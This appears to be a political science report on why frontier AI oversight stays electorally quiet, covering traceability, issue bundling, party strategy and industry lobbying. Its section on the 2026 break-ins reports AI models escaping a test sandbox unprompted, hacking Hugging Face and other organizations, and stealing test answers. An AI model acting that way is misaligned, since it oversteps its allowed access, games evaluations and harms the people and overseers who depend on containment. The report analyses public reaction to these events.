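Suppose that Congress passes a weak rule on model testing, which lets each developer choose and pay its own tester. Voters would notice no immediate effect. If the tests miss a dangerous capability, the harm might come two years later, as a cyberattack on a hospital. Investigators would have to establish that the attackers used an AI model, which model it was, and whether a stricter test would have caught the problem. Even then, to hold a representative responsible, a voter would need to know that the developer had picked the tester,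 that Congress had allowed this, and how the representative had voted on a long bipartisan bill. A strong rule would win its supporters no more votes, because voters would not notice the attacks it prevented.

Since all three conditions must hold, the losses multiply. As an invented example, suppose 800 of 1,000 voters notice a higher bill, half of those connect it to a data center that officials approved, and half of those know which candidate approved it. That leaves 200 voters who can hold someone responsible. For the testing rule, suppose all 1,000 hear about the hospital, one in ten of them learns that the testing was at fault, and one in ten of those knows how their representative voted. That leaves 10, even though the harm was much worse and everyone knew about it.

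Hamel tested the theory on two job programs of the 1930s, which Democrats had championed and Republicans had mostly opposed. The Works Progress Administration hired people directly and paid them with government checks. The Public Works Administration paid private contractors, who did the hiring, so many of its beneficiaries did not know that the government funded their wages. Counties at the 90th percentile of Works Progress Administration spending became about 1.5 percentage points more Democratic than counties at the 10th percentile. Public Works Administration spending had no detectable effect on votes.

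This is good evidence that traceability matters, but Hamel also cites a contrary result. In a 2023 study by Rendleman and Yoder, governors gained votes after enacting a state tax credit for low earners, even though recipients of such credits often do not realize that the money comes from the government. Both cases also concern benefits that people received, whereas the benefit of frontier oversight is the absence of a harm, which is harder to notice than a paycheck or a tax refund.

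Legislators appear to understand this. *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* reports two survey experiments in which political elites responded to how traceable both the policy and the problem were. A legislator with limited time therefore has a reason to work on electricity prices before model testing, whatever the relative risks.

President Trump is a partial exception, because some voters did connect him with AI policy. In AP-NORC's September poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), who reported the results for the Associated Press, spoke to a science teacher in Utah who was frustrated by Trump's opposition to regulation. But Trump was not on the ballot in 2026, so these voters could only have voted against other Republicans, some of whom were sponsoring oversight bills.

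### One vote for many issues

Even a voter who traces a harm perfectly has only one vote, and must use it to choose a candidate who also has positions on everything else. Besley and Coate (2000), in *Issue Unbundling Via Citizens' Initiatives*, argued that policy on a particular issue can therefore end up far from what most citizens want. A ballot measure "unbundles" an issue by letting citizens vote on it separately. In the published version, Besley and Coate (2008) identified three reasons why competition between candidates may fail to bring policy on an issue into line with opinion, all of which depend on citizens having a single vote for a whole bundle of issues.

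The voter in the earlier worked example stood at 9 on AI control, gave the issue a weight of 0.05, and voted for party A, which stood at 2, because A was closer on the economy. If the same ballot included a measure to move AI policy from 2 to 8, the economy would not influence the voter's choice on the measure, since the measure does not affect it. The voter would lose 49 × 0.05 = 2.45 if the measure failed and 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 if it passed, and so would support it. Any weight above zero would give the same answer. If 100 voters all had these views, party A and the measure it opposes would both win by 100 to 0.

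This is how opponents of data centers could win 40 of 41 local contests on the same day that AI ranked last among the things that drove votes. Candidates would be wrong to conclude from the local results that data centers would decide the next Senate race, or from the 1% that people did not mind them.

Letting people vote on frontier AI oversight separately from other issues would probably help its supporters, because public opinion is so lopsided in its favor. But the three main proposals are in Congress, and the United States has no national ballot measures. Many states allow citizens to put laws on the ballot, though a measure on model testing would be harder to explain than one on a local building, and companies would have good reason to spend heavily against it. Primary elections separate the issues to a lesser degree, because candidates of the same party tend to agree on the economy.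 If they disagreed about AI, even a voter who gave it little weight could choose between them on that basis.

### The break-ins of 2026 as a test

If voters ignore frontier AI because its harms are invisible, remote and hard to explain, a shock ought to change their minds. The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined it more precisely as an event that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. He argued that such events give groups who want change an opportunity to point to the failure of existing policy.

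The summer of 2026 brought the kind of incident that might make frontier AI a voting issue. On July 16 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the models were taking a test of their hacking ability in a sandbox meant to isolate them from the internet. Without being instructed to, they broke out and stole the test answers from Hugging Face, and they were loose for several days before OpenAI realized. Anthropic then checked its records and found that Claude models had broken into three organizations from supposedly sealed environments, as early as April.

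These events meet some of Birkland's conditions better than others. They were sudden, and the public heard about the Hugging Face attack within days of its announcement. They also showed that much greater harm was possible. But the damage was limited, and it fell on technology companies and their customers, not on a town or a group of patients.

Opinion hardly moved, as far as polls from before and after can show.

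| What people said | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 63% (Center for AI Safety, survey published in June) | 64% (Ortutay and Sanders, September poll) |
| Support for independent safety checks | 89% (Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), June) | 86% (Quinnipiac University Poll, September) |
| AI as the one top issue | 1% (Navigator Research, May) | 1% (Cygnal, November) |

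The comparison is rough. In the second row, Quinnipiac's question mentioned that standards might slow development, while Verasight's asked about review before deployment. The polls in the third row asked different groups different questions. Support for safety checks was so high in June that it had little room to rise. Any of these rows could hide a change of a few points, but a large change would probably show in the first or the third.

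Other measures did rise, though not clearly because of the break-ins. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 30% of Americans were angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19% in late 2024, but opinion had been souring for more than a year and a half before the first disclosure. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans in September worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Without the same question from June, there is no way to tell how many of them had begun to worry over the summer.

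Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests a reason for the small effect. Engagious, a research firm that tests political messages, had groups of conservative and liberal men and women react moment by moment to a script on AI risk. The first script, tested on July 28 and 29, cited warnings by AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of the attack, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks that had seemed speculative now seemed plausible.

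The groups were small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the attack may not explain the whole result. Participants also heard the story from start to finish, which few voters would. Still, the result suggests that the break-ins could have persuaded people and that most people never heard about them. News of the attack mainly reached those who already followed AI. Rep. Lieu used it to argue for a shutdown law in his office's *AI models are escaping their cages*, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "warning shot".

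The people who did follow the story disagreed about what it meant. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argued in Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that headlines about machines going rogue were misleading and distracted from the real problem. Opponents of regulation can use such disagreement to argue that the law does not need to change.

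The break-ins also did little to meet Arnold's other two conditions. Anyone paying attention could see a harm, but voters had no obvious government decision to blame and no representative who had made one. Politicians could be accused only of failing to act, as nearly all of them had. The evidence of 2026 therefore counts against the idea that any alarming incident will make frontier AI an electoral issue. It is much weaker evidence about an incident with many identifiable victims, especially one that followed a publicized vote to weaken the rules.

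### Whether voters have their priorities right

Another possibility is that voters are sensible to give frontier AI little weight. Rent and medical bills affect a household now, while the harm from an uncontrolled model is a possibility that experts dispute. Voters do seem to respond to AI harms that are personal. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier.

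It is more reasonable for voters to set AI aside when the parties do not differ on it. In AP-NORC's poll, few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, so most had little reason to vote on it.

People who say they are worried about human survival may be giving that worry too little weight by their own standards. Suppose that electing one party would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in a thousand. A person who expects to live another 40 years would gain about two weeks of life expectancy, and everyone else in the country would gain something similar. Many people would accept higher grocery prices for that. But the argument depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which is invented. If the reduction were one in ten million, the gain would be about two minutes.

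Evidence also suggests that voters undervalue prevention in general. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, which people can see arriving, but not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about 15 dollars in later damage. If voters treat AI the same way, they would rank frontier oversight low whether the risk was trivial or grave, so its rank is weak evidence of how much oversight is worth. Voting on prices was reasonable given what the candidates offered in 2026, but it didn't mean voters had considered model testing and decided it doesn't matter.

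### Data centers as a stand-in for AI

The other objection is that voters did vote on AI, by voting against data centers. Turner Lee and West call data centers "a convenient proxy" for larger debates about technology. Ordinary people can do little about an AI company's decisions, but a data center needs local permits, and they can oppose it at a hearing. The protests at 142 sites in 42 states on July 18, 2026, fit this reading. Their organizer, the conservative group Humans First, campaigns against the concentration of power in AI companies as well as for each community's right to decide.

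The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes the best evidence on the other side, a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans designed by the Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere. He asked people whether they would support four kinds of facility nearby, and scored the answers from 0 for strong opposition to 1 for strong support. Petrochemical plants scored 0.37, data centers 0.51, car factories 0.57 and e-commerce warehouses 0.61. What people thought a facility would do to their community's quality of life influenced their answers nearly three times as much as any other factor, including electricity prices and pollution. People seemed to judge a data center as they would any other large industrial project.

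Opposition has since risen, from 49% early in 2026 to 61% in the summer, according to PBS News. The break-ins explain little of this rise, since the summer survey in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ended on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. A petrochemical plant would not normally lose so much support in a few months, so something more than noise and traffic may be involved. The cause could be unease about AI, or it could be that many more people now had a data center planned near them or had seen an advertisement about one.

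The survey could not settle the question because the published account does not say how respondents felt about AI. "Quality of life" could also include a dislike of what goes on inside the building. A better test would describe the same facility to two random groups, telling one that it will train AI models and the other that it will store bank records. If both groups were equally opposed, a promise to cover power costs and reduce noise might satisfy most opponents, as some polling on moratoriums already suggests. If the group told about AI were much more opposed, such promises would leave part of the complaint unanswered, and a candidate might win those voters with a promise about the models.

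## Why parties avoid taking sides on AI

Few candidates in 2026 promised voters anything about AI models themselves, although more than eight in ten Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies. A party considering a clear stand on frontier oversight has to think about how its rivals would respond and which of its own supporters would object, even if the stand seems likely to win votes and lose few.

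### Goals that everyone shares

The spatial model assumes that parties compete by choosing positions. Donald Stokes objected in *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963) that many important issues offer no rival positions to choose. In the 1952 presidential campaign, Republicans attacked corruption in Washington, and Democrats could not plausibly defend it. Stokes called corruption a valence issue, meaning that nearly everyone wants the same result and parties compete over who can deliver it. On a position issue, such as abortion, voters and parties are divided over which result they want.

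Later theorists brought valence into the model by adding a term, c, for how competent the voter thinks a party is:

U = − Σ wᵢ (vᵢ − pᵢ)² + c

In the earlier example, the voter who gave AI control a weight of 0.05 scored party A at −3.40 and party B at −3.85. If that voter's trust in B came to exceed their trust in A by more than 0.45, they would vote for B, even though neither party had changed its position and they gave AI control no more weight than before.

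Much of the argument about AI is over shared goals of this kind. Nearly every politician wants the economy to grow and the country to stay ahead of its competitors. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes President Trump's September rejection of calls for a slowdown: "whoever wins AI, wins". Keeping AI under human control is a shared goal too. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) found that in December 2025 support for more AI regulation was about equally high in both parties, which was true of few other issues.

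The two goals conflict when a rule would delay a model, and that conflict is a position issue. One person may think a safety test is worth a three-month delay, while another thinks the delay would give China the lead. A politician can put off the choice by endorsing both goals, as Trump did when he said "we can put guardrails" on AI while staying ahead.

Valence issues such as prices can still decide elections, since voters punish the party in power when prices rise. But voters have little idea which party has done better at keeping AI safe.

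### An issue that no party owns

John Petrocik developed the idea of issue ownership in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case Study* (1996). A party owns an issue when voters have long thought it handles the problem better than its rivals, usually because its supporters care about the problem and the party has worked on it for years. Democrats have owned social welfare, and Republicans have owned taxes. Petrocik argued that candidates mostly try to make the election about their own party's issues rather than win arguments on their opponents' issues. A party can also hold an issue temporarily, which he called a lease, when the other side is in office and things go badly.

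If this is right, a party has little reason to spend money raising an issue that no party owns, because the voters it persuaded to care about AI might decide that the other party would handle it better.

AI is such an issue. In Pew Research Center's July 2026 survey, 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy. The table compares AI with some of the other issues in Pew's *Republican Party advantage on immigration narrows*. The last column combines the people who agreed strongly with either party, using data from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026).

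| Policy area | Agree with Republicans | Agree with Democrats | Agree with neither | Agree strongly with either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 23% | 22% | 51% | 17% |
| Budget deficit | 31% | 33% | 33% | 27% |
| Health care | 28% | 42% | 28% | 37% |
| Economy | 36% | 37% | 25% | 34% |
| Immigration | 41% | 36% | 21% | 43% |

On the eleven other issues, the share agreeing with neither party ranged from 21% to 33%. The parties were also about level on the economy, but most people had picked a side on that issue, whereas on AI only a small share agreed with each party.

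Pew's question did not offer "don't know" as an answer, so the 51% must include both people who knew and disliked the two parties' positions and people who did not know them. The second group is probably large, since the parties have said so little about AI that even a well-informed voter would struggle to describe their positions. Either way, a party could still win voters over on the issue.

Democrats may have begun to take sides on AI. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reported polls in four swing districts where voters trusted Democrats over Republicans, by seven to ten points, to hold AI executives accountable. The polls warrant caution because the Democratic group Tomorrow Together commissioned them and then ran advertisements based on them. Holding executives accountable is also an old Democratic theme, so the result may show only the party's usual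 advantage on questions about corporations. A question about staying ahead of China might have favored Republicans.

### Parties that disagree with themselves

Both parties are divided on many AI questions. Trump and many other Republicans argue that data centers bring jobs and that the United States must advance faster than China, while Governor Abbott of Texas wants restrictions, according to *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026). *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (Levy, 2026) describes how Democrats have grown more hostile to data centers, while the building trades unions, whose members construct them, lobby for them in Congress and statehouses. Environmental groups oppose them. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered a one-year ban on large data centers. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania declared in 2025 that his state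 was "all in on AI", but a year later he was calling for new guardrails.

In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) sorts the people trying to influence AI policy into six groups, and the two with the most money work in both parties. The network backed by venture capitalists and OpenAI's president has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. So does the network backed by Anthropic, which wants binding rules for frontier developers. Some conservative populists distrust the technology companies that Trump champions.

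Two votes in 2025 showed how shallow party unity on AI could be. In May the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Republicans in swing districts voted for it, but they were voting on the budget as a whole. On July 1 the Senate voted on the moratorium separately and removed it 99 to 1, with even its chief sponsor, the Republican Ted Cruz, voting to remove it.

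A party whose supporters disagree about AI can have good reason to stay silent. Suppose 1,000 voters are split evenly between two parties, A and B, and B comes out for strict licensing of frontier models. If 30 of A's voters switch, B leads by 530 to 470. But if 70 of B's own supporters, say people who fear for their jobs, also stay home in protest, B loses by 470 to 460. Each voter who switches moves the margin by two and each who stays home moves it by one, so B gains only if the number who stay home is less than twice the number who switch. Both numbers would probably be small, since few people vote on frontier AI. Party leaders may worry more about donors and allied groups, who do follow the issue.

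### Dismissing, adopting or opposing

Bonnie Meguid's *Competition Between Unequals* (2005) examined how green and radical-right parties fared in Western Europe between 1970 and 2000. It describes three ways a large party can respond when a small rival raises a new issue. The large party can say nothing, which suggests to voters that the issue does not matter. It can adopt the rival's position and try to take its voters. Or it can openly oppose that position, which draws attention to the issue and strengthens the rival's reputation as its owner.

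A large party may oppose a smaller party's position to hurt another large party, even if this helps the smaller party grow. If the French Socialists attack the radical right, for example, the radical right may grow mainly at the expense of the mainstream right. Adopting a smaller party's position works best early, before voters have decided which party owns the issue.

American parties are in a somewhat different situation, because the candidates who raised data centers in 2026 mostly belonged to one of the two large parties. Still, Republicans tried all three responses at once. In Ohio, they spent nothing on data center advertisements, while Democrats spent nearly $28 million. In Texas, Abbott adopted much of the critics' case and promised to take away the industry's tax break. Trump opposed the critics, saying in August that if he were a mayor or governor he "would absolutely want" a large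 data center.

Dismissing the issue did not work in Ohio, where Senator Jon Husted lost to Sherrod Brown. That approach depends on voters hearing little about the issue, and $28 million buys a lot of airtime. But Democrats did well nearly everywhere, so Husted might have lost anyway.

Some Republicans in Congress took up oversight of frontier AI early by co-sponsoring testing and licensing bills. Whether or not they intended it, this made it harder for Democrats to claim the issue. Meguid's theory suggests that a Republican campaign against oversight would give Democrats ownership of the issue, which they do not yet have.

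### When it pays to raise a neglected issue

*Political Entrepreneurs* (2020), by Catherine De Vries and Sara Hobolt, examines how newcomers compete with established parties. An issue entrepreneur is a party or politician who promotes a neglected issue and takes a distinct position on it to win votes. Parties that regularly govern avoid this because they already benefit from the existing issues and a new one might split their supporters. Parties that keep losing have less at stake. De Vries and Hobolt argue that an entrepreneur gains most from an issue that cuts across the usual division between left and right, because rivals cannot copy the new position without dividing their own members. Opposition to European integration was one such issue because the large parties of left and right had both built the European Union and both had voters who disliked it.

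Frontier oversight cuts across party lines in this way, so it ought to attract entrepreneurs. But a mild position is too easy to copy, since any rival can also say that AI should be safe. An entrepreneur therefore needs a demand that established politicians will not match and enough voters who care about it.

Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, came closest to making AI an electoral issue in 2026. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that he called for a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He also said that AI was the most important issue of the election. His victory shows that a candidate can take this position and win a competitive state. It doesn't show that the position won him votes, because he tied AI to jobs and affordability, and Democrats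 flipped more than 40 House seats that year.

El-Sayed ran inside a large party, as American politicians who take up new issues usually do, because the voting system punishes small parties. In other countries, new parties take up these issues. Japan's Team Mirai won seats by campaigning on AI, though it promised more AI.

Sometimes a new issue changes who belongs to which party. Carmines and Stimson traced one such case in *Issue Evolution* (1989). Until the early 1960s, both American parties contained supporters and opponents of civil rights for Black Americans. Liberal Democrats gained many Senate seats in 1958, and in 1964 the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater, who had voted against the Civil Rights Act. Politicians divided along party lines first, then party activists, and voters followed over the next years as they came to see the difference. Most issues don't change party membership.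 They interest specialists for a while and disappear, or the parties make them part of an existing dispute.

By this account, a realignment over frontier AI should show up in Congress, where the revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act have no Republican backers, though that is an early sign at most. There are also a few partisan differences among the public. The Washington Times (2026) reported Pew figures showing that 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners had a lot or some trust in the United States to regulate AI well, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Democrats could be less trusting because a Republican is president, in which case the gap would shrink or reverse after a change of government.

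### What members of parliament say about AI

The best evidence on whether parties avoid AI comes from *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), which draws on 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A search for terms related to AI and automation in many languages found 19,411 speeches. A large language model, which did not see the speaker's party, then picked out those that connected AI to work and recorded whether the speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity and what response they proposed. The model agreed with a human coder about relevance on 97.8% of 538 speeches and on 85.8% of 190 speeches chosen to be difficult.

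The share of speeches that mentioned AI or related technologies rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. That share is small, but it is weak evidence that parties avoid the subject, because a parliament that divided its speeches evenly among 60 subjects would give each about 1.7%. Among the speeches that mentioned these technologies, the share that concerned work rose faster, from 18.0% to 33.8%.

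Most of the responses that speakers proposed (55.2%) called for enablement, meaning investment and support for AI adoption. Another 21.8% called for regulation and restriction, 20.6% for training workers, and 2.3% for compensating those who lose out. Economists and political scientists had expected the politics of automation to be mainly about compensation. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that there may not yet be enough people who have clearly lost from AI to organize around it.

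Party families devoted similar amounts of attention to AI and work, but disagreed about whether AI was a threat or an opportunity. Among radical-left speeches with a clear view, about nine in ten described AI as a threat to workers. Liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties mentioned opportunity in 80% to 86% of such speeches. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally, and on balance favored adoption. Greens more often described AI as a threat, but split evenly between regulating it and enabling it.

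Surprisingly, the radical right sounded much like the mainstream right on AI. Earlier research had found that workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to support radical right parties, so these parties had an obvious opening to campaign against AI. Chueri and Törnberg think that national competition is a more familiar theme for them than workplace protection. In De Vries and Hobolt's terms, the radical right has so far left the anti-AI position to the radical left, at least in parliament.

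Governing parties were more likely to describe AI as an opportunity, while opposition parties were more likely to describe it as a threat and call for regulation, even after the analysis controlled for party family, country and year. This fits the idea that parties out of power have more to gain from raising a new problem, though the study can't show that entering government changes a party's view of AI.

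The study has a serious limit as evidence about frontier oversight, because it covers only AI and work. The second step discarded roughly 14,000 speeches that the keyword search had found, and these would have included any speech that demanded licenses for the most capable models without mentioning jobs. Even the speeches coded as favoring regulation were mostly about other things, with copyright and the protection of creative work and the media accounting for 36.1% of them. The data also end in April 2026, before the break-ins became public. The finding that most parties favor adoption therefore does not show that they oppose testing or licensing, since a member of parliament can want both more AI in hospitals and stricter rules for the companies that build the models.

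### Promises in manifestos

In Britain's general election of July 2024, a large party did take a position on frontier oversight. Labour's manifesto promised binding regulation on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It also promised to remove planning barriers to new data centers, so Labour embraced both shared goals. The Conservatives, who had hosted the first international AI safety summit the year before, promised over £1.5 billion for large computing clusters and support for research into safe use, but no comparable law.

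Here the parties differed on paper, but the difference hardly featured in the campaign. Labour won a large majority, and in its first program the new government said it would "seek to establish" legislation on the most powerful models. The program listed no bill, and the government had not introduced one by the end of 2025. Voters had no reason to remember the promise, so the government risked little by delaying. The sequence also matches the pattern Chueri and Törnberg describe, in which parties become more enthusiastic about AI once they are in government.

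The 2024 Republican platform was blunter, promising to repeal President Biden's "dangerous" executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but by 2026 his administration was reviewing models before release. So the two parties were further apart on frontier oversight in 2024, when hardly anyone was campaigning on AI, than the White House's later conduct suggests.

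### What the 2026 campaigns said

Campaigns talked about AI a great deal in 2026, if data centers count as an AI issue. AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, found that candidates and outside groups had spent $173 million on data center advertisements in the general election by the end of October. Democrats accounted for $140 million and Republicans for $28 million. More than half of the money went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put total spending on political advertisements at more than $7 billion for the whole election cycle. Data center advertisements made up about 2.5% of that, and the share would be somewhat higher if we could count the general election alone.

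Almost all of these advertisements were negative. When Axios asked AdImpact for a commercial that made an openly positive case for data centers, the firm could not find one. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported a separate analysis of digital advertisements by the political strategy firm Absecon Group, which found that 636 campaigns criticized data centers or called for more regulation of them, while 10 defended them. The article's party breakdown of 342 Democratic campaigns, 236 Republican and 58 others apparently describes the critics, since it adds up to 636.

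By that count, more than a third of the critics were Republicans, although Democrats spent five times as much as Republicans on the ads AdImpact tracked. Both can be true because most campaigns in the Absecon analysis spent less than $500. Many local Republicans opposed data centers, but Democrats running for Senate and governor made the issue a major theme. In one state legislative race near Philadelphia, where residents had fought a planned cluster of data centers, the two parties spent about the same amount on the subject.

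Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) covers a wider set of messages. The group, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, found "tech accountability" messages in 136 races for Congress or governor between July and the end of October. It counted 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones, so both sides used such messages in about 17 races. The group wants Democrats to adopt this theme, and the report's introduction gives the Democratic count as "over 130" instead of 125. But the report's method is reasonably clear, and it links to an advertisement from each campaign.

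The count is weak evidence about frontier AI. The group searched television captions for terms such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online". "AI" was not among the terms it listed, so the search could have missed an advertisement about uncontrolled models that used none of those phrases. The most common messages linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption. The report lists candidates "warning of AI's dangers" as one of several less common themes, along with advertisements about AI systems that deny health coverage. Nobody seems to have published a count of advertisements about the dangers of AI itself, but the number was probably small, since the researchers most eager to find such messages gave them little space.

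Even groups that exist to influence AI policy mostly did not campaign on it. Two competing networks of super PACs put more than $50 million into nearly 50 races, and Curi found that their advertisements largely avoided AI. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. The Texas Tribune (2026) had reported the same pattern in the spring primaries. Candidates backed by these groups often expressed support for AI on their websites, where interested people would look, but the advertisements that reached everyone else were about other subjects. These groups could afford as much message testing as anyone, so their avoidance of the subject is fairly strong evidence that they did not think AI policy would win votes.

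### Which AI issues divide the parties

Parties have talked about AI more each year and some have spent heavily on it, so the claim that they avoid it is too broad. But they have mostly chosen the parts of the issue that fit disputes they already had.

The clearest division in the United States is over corporate power. Democrats raised it far more often and tied Republicans to technology executives who had donated to Trump's inauguration. Democrats have long criticized corporate power, and AI companies are a new target.

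Federal preemption is starting to divide the parties too. Tomorrow Together spent $4 million attacking four House Republicans for their 2025 vote on the moratorium, and all four lost. A Republican who wanted to avoid such attacks could oppose the next moratorium.

Data centers still divide candidates more than parties, even though Democrats bought most of the advertisements. On jobs, the parliamentary study shows a division between left and right in many countries, though the strongest opposition comes from radical-left parties that seldom lead governments. Lawmakers have so far written bipartisan bills on children's safety.

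Disagreements over frontier AI oversight are still sharper within the parties than between them. Both parties include supporters of strict rules, and opponents of such rules give money to both. In 2026, a Michigan voter could choose between Senate candidates based on their positions on oversight, but most Americans could not do so in their own races.

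## How AI companies influence the rules, out of sight and in public

Voters and parties have paid little attention to frontier AI, but lawmakers in California, Brussels and Washington have been writing rules for it. The companies those rules would cover study every draft. In 2026 they also entered politics openly, spending tens of millions of dollars on congressional races. Most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost.

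### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper uses the term "quiet politics" for rule-making that few voters follow. His book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated the control of companies, above all hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. According to *Quiet politics*, a review of the book, managers of large firms got the rules they preferred in all four countries, often against substantial political opposition. The rules differed between countries because managers wanted different things, rather than because of which party was in power.

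Culpepper argues that voters can follow only a few issues and rarely follow takeover law, so politicians can side with managers on it without losing votes and would gain none by opposing them. Legislators and journalists also know far less about it than managers do, so they tend to accept the managers' view of what would work. Governments then often leave the drafting to an informal committee, where managers can set the terms of the discussion before most politicians take an interest.

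In the Netherlands, the Peters Committee of 1997 was asked to write a voluntary code of best practice for companies. Its chair was a former chief executive. Pension funds, the stock exchange and an association of companies that issue shares were represented, but unions were not. Companies essentially ignored its forty recommendations, so it failed as an attempt at self-regulation. But managers kept their defenses against takeovers, which was mainly what they had wanted.

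This advantage depends on the public paying little attention. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) quotes Culpepper's summary that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Once many voters care, journalists have a reason to learn the details, politicians see a chance to win votes, and managers have to win over the public. In Switzerland, the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, and people learned how much its managers had earned. Five years later, campaigners launched a popular initiative against "fat-cat salaries". Business opposed it, but 67.9% of voters approved it in March 2013.

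Frontier AI seems well suited to quiet politics. Few people vote on it, and the gap in knowledge between companies and officials is wider than in takeover law. A developer knows what data went into a model, what the tests found and which faults its engineers never fixed, while an official knows only what the company discloses or the law lets the government find out. Companies also write some of the rules themselves. California's SB 53 makes a developer follow its own safety framework, but the developer decides most of its contents.

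### Who cares, and who pays

Political scientists have two well-known ways of predicting who will dominate the making of a rule. In a 1986 article on American regulation, William Gormley sorted subjects by how much the public cares about them and how technical they are, and named each combination. The AI examples in the table were added for this report.

| | Simple subject | Technical subject |
|---|---|---|
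| **Public cares a lot** | Hearing-room politics, led by politicians and citizens' groups. Example: a data center near a town | Operating-room politics, shared between politicians and expert officials. Example: testing rules after an AI disaster |
| **Public cares little** | Street-level politics, left to junior officials. Example: whether a town office may answer mail with a chatbot | Board-room politics, led by companies and specialist officials. Example: testing rules for frontier models today |

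The grid may complicate Culpepper's argument, because public concern about frontier AI would make the subject more salient but no less technical. Politicians who wanted strict tests would still have to ask someone how to test a model, and most of the people who know work for the developers. Data centers are easier for politicians, because a mayor can judge noise and water use without help from the company that wants to build one.

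James Q. Wilson's grid, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), asks who gains from a rule and who pays for it.

| Benefits | Costs | Wilson's name | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread widely | Fall on a few | Entrepreneurial politics | Licenses for frontier models |
| Go to a few | Spread widely | Client politics | Tax breaks for data centers |
| Go to a few | Fall on a few | Interest-group politics | Copyright rules that set publishers against developers |
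| Spread widely | Spread widely | Majoritarian politics | A national slowdown in AI that everyone would feel |

Licensing rules would impose large costs on a few companies and spread small benefits across the public, and bills of that kind usually struggle. Suppose that each year a testing rule would cost five developers $50 million each and spare 340 million Americans an expected $2 of harm each. The country would gain $680 million at a cost of $250 million. But few people would write to Congress over $2, while each developer would be willing to spend nearly $50 million a year to stop the rule.

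Wilson knew that such laws sometimes pass, as American car safety and clean air laws did in the 1960s and 1970s. They need what he called a policy entrepreneur, someone who stirs up latent public feeling and puts the industry on the defensive, as Ralph Nader did over car safety. State Senator Scott Wiener in California and Assemblymember Alex Bores in New York have tried to do this for frontier AI.

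Companies can respond by persuading other people that the rules would harm them too. Morgan and Ibsen describe how German banks fought European rules on how much capital they had to hold. The banks argued that the rules would make it harder for small firms to get credit. Other businesses and unions joined them, and the requirements became looser. Opponents of AI regulation similarly warn that it would hurt start-ups or let China win the AI race. If enough people believe this, they no longer see licensing as a rule that burdens only a few rich companies.

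### Keeping questions off the agenda

Both grids assume that a proposal exists. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that power also includes keeping a proposal from ever reaching a decision. A company that defeats a bill uses power visibly, but if it leads legislators to expect so much trouble that nobody writes the bill, it has used this other kind of power and researchers have no vote to count.

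This theory is hard to refute, because any missing law could be explained as the result of hidden power when perhaps nobody wanted it. Frontier AI offers better evidence than most subjects, because some attempts to keep it off the agenda were in writing. The House's 2025 moratorium would have blocked state AI laws regardless of what they required, so its supporters did not have to argue that any particular law was bad.

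### Five attempts to write rules

Five episodes since 2024 make it possible to check how well Culpepper's argument fits AI.

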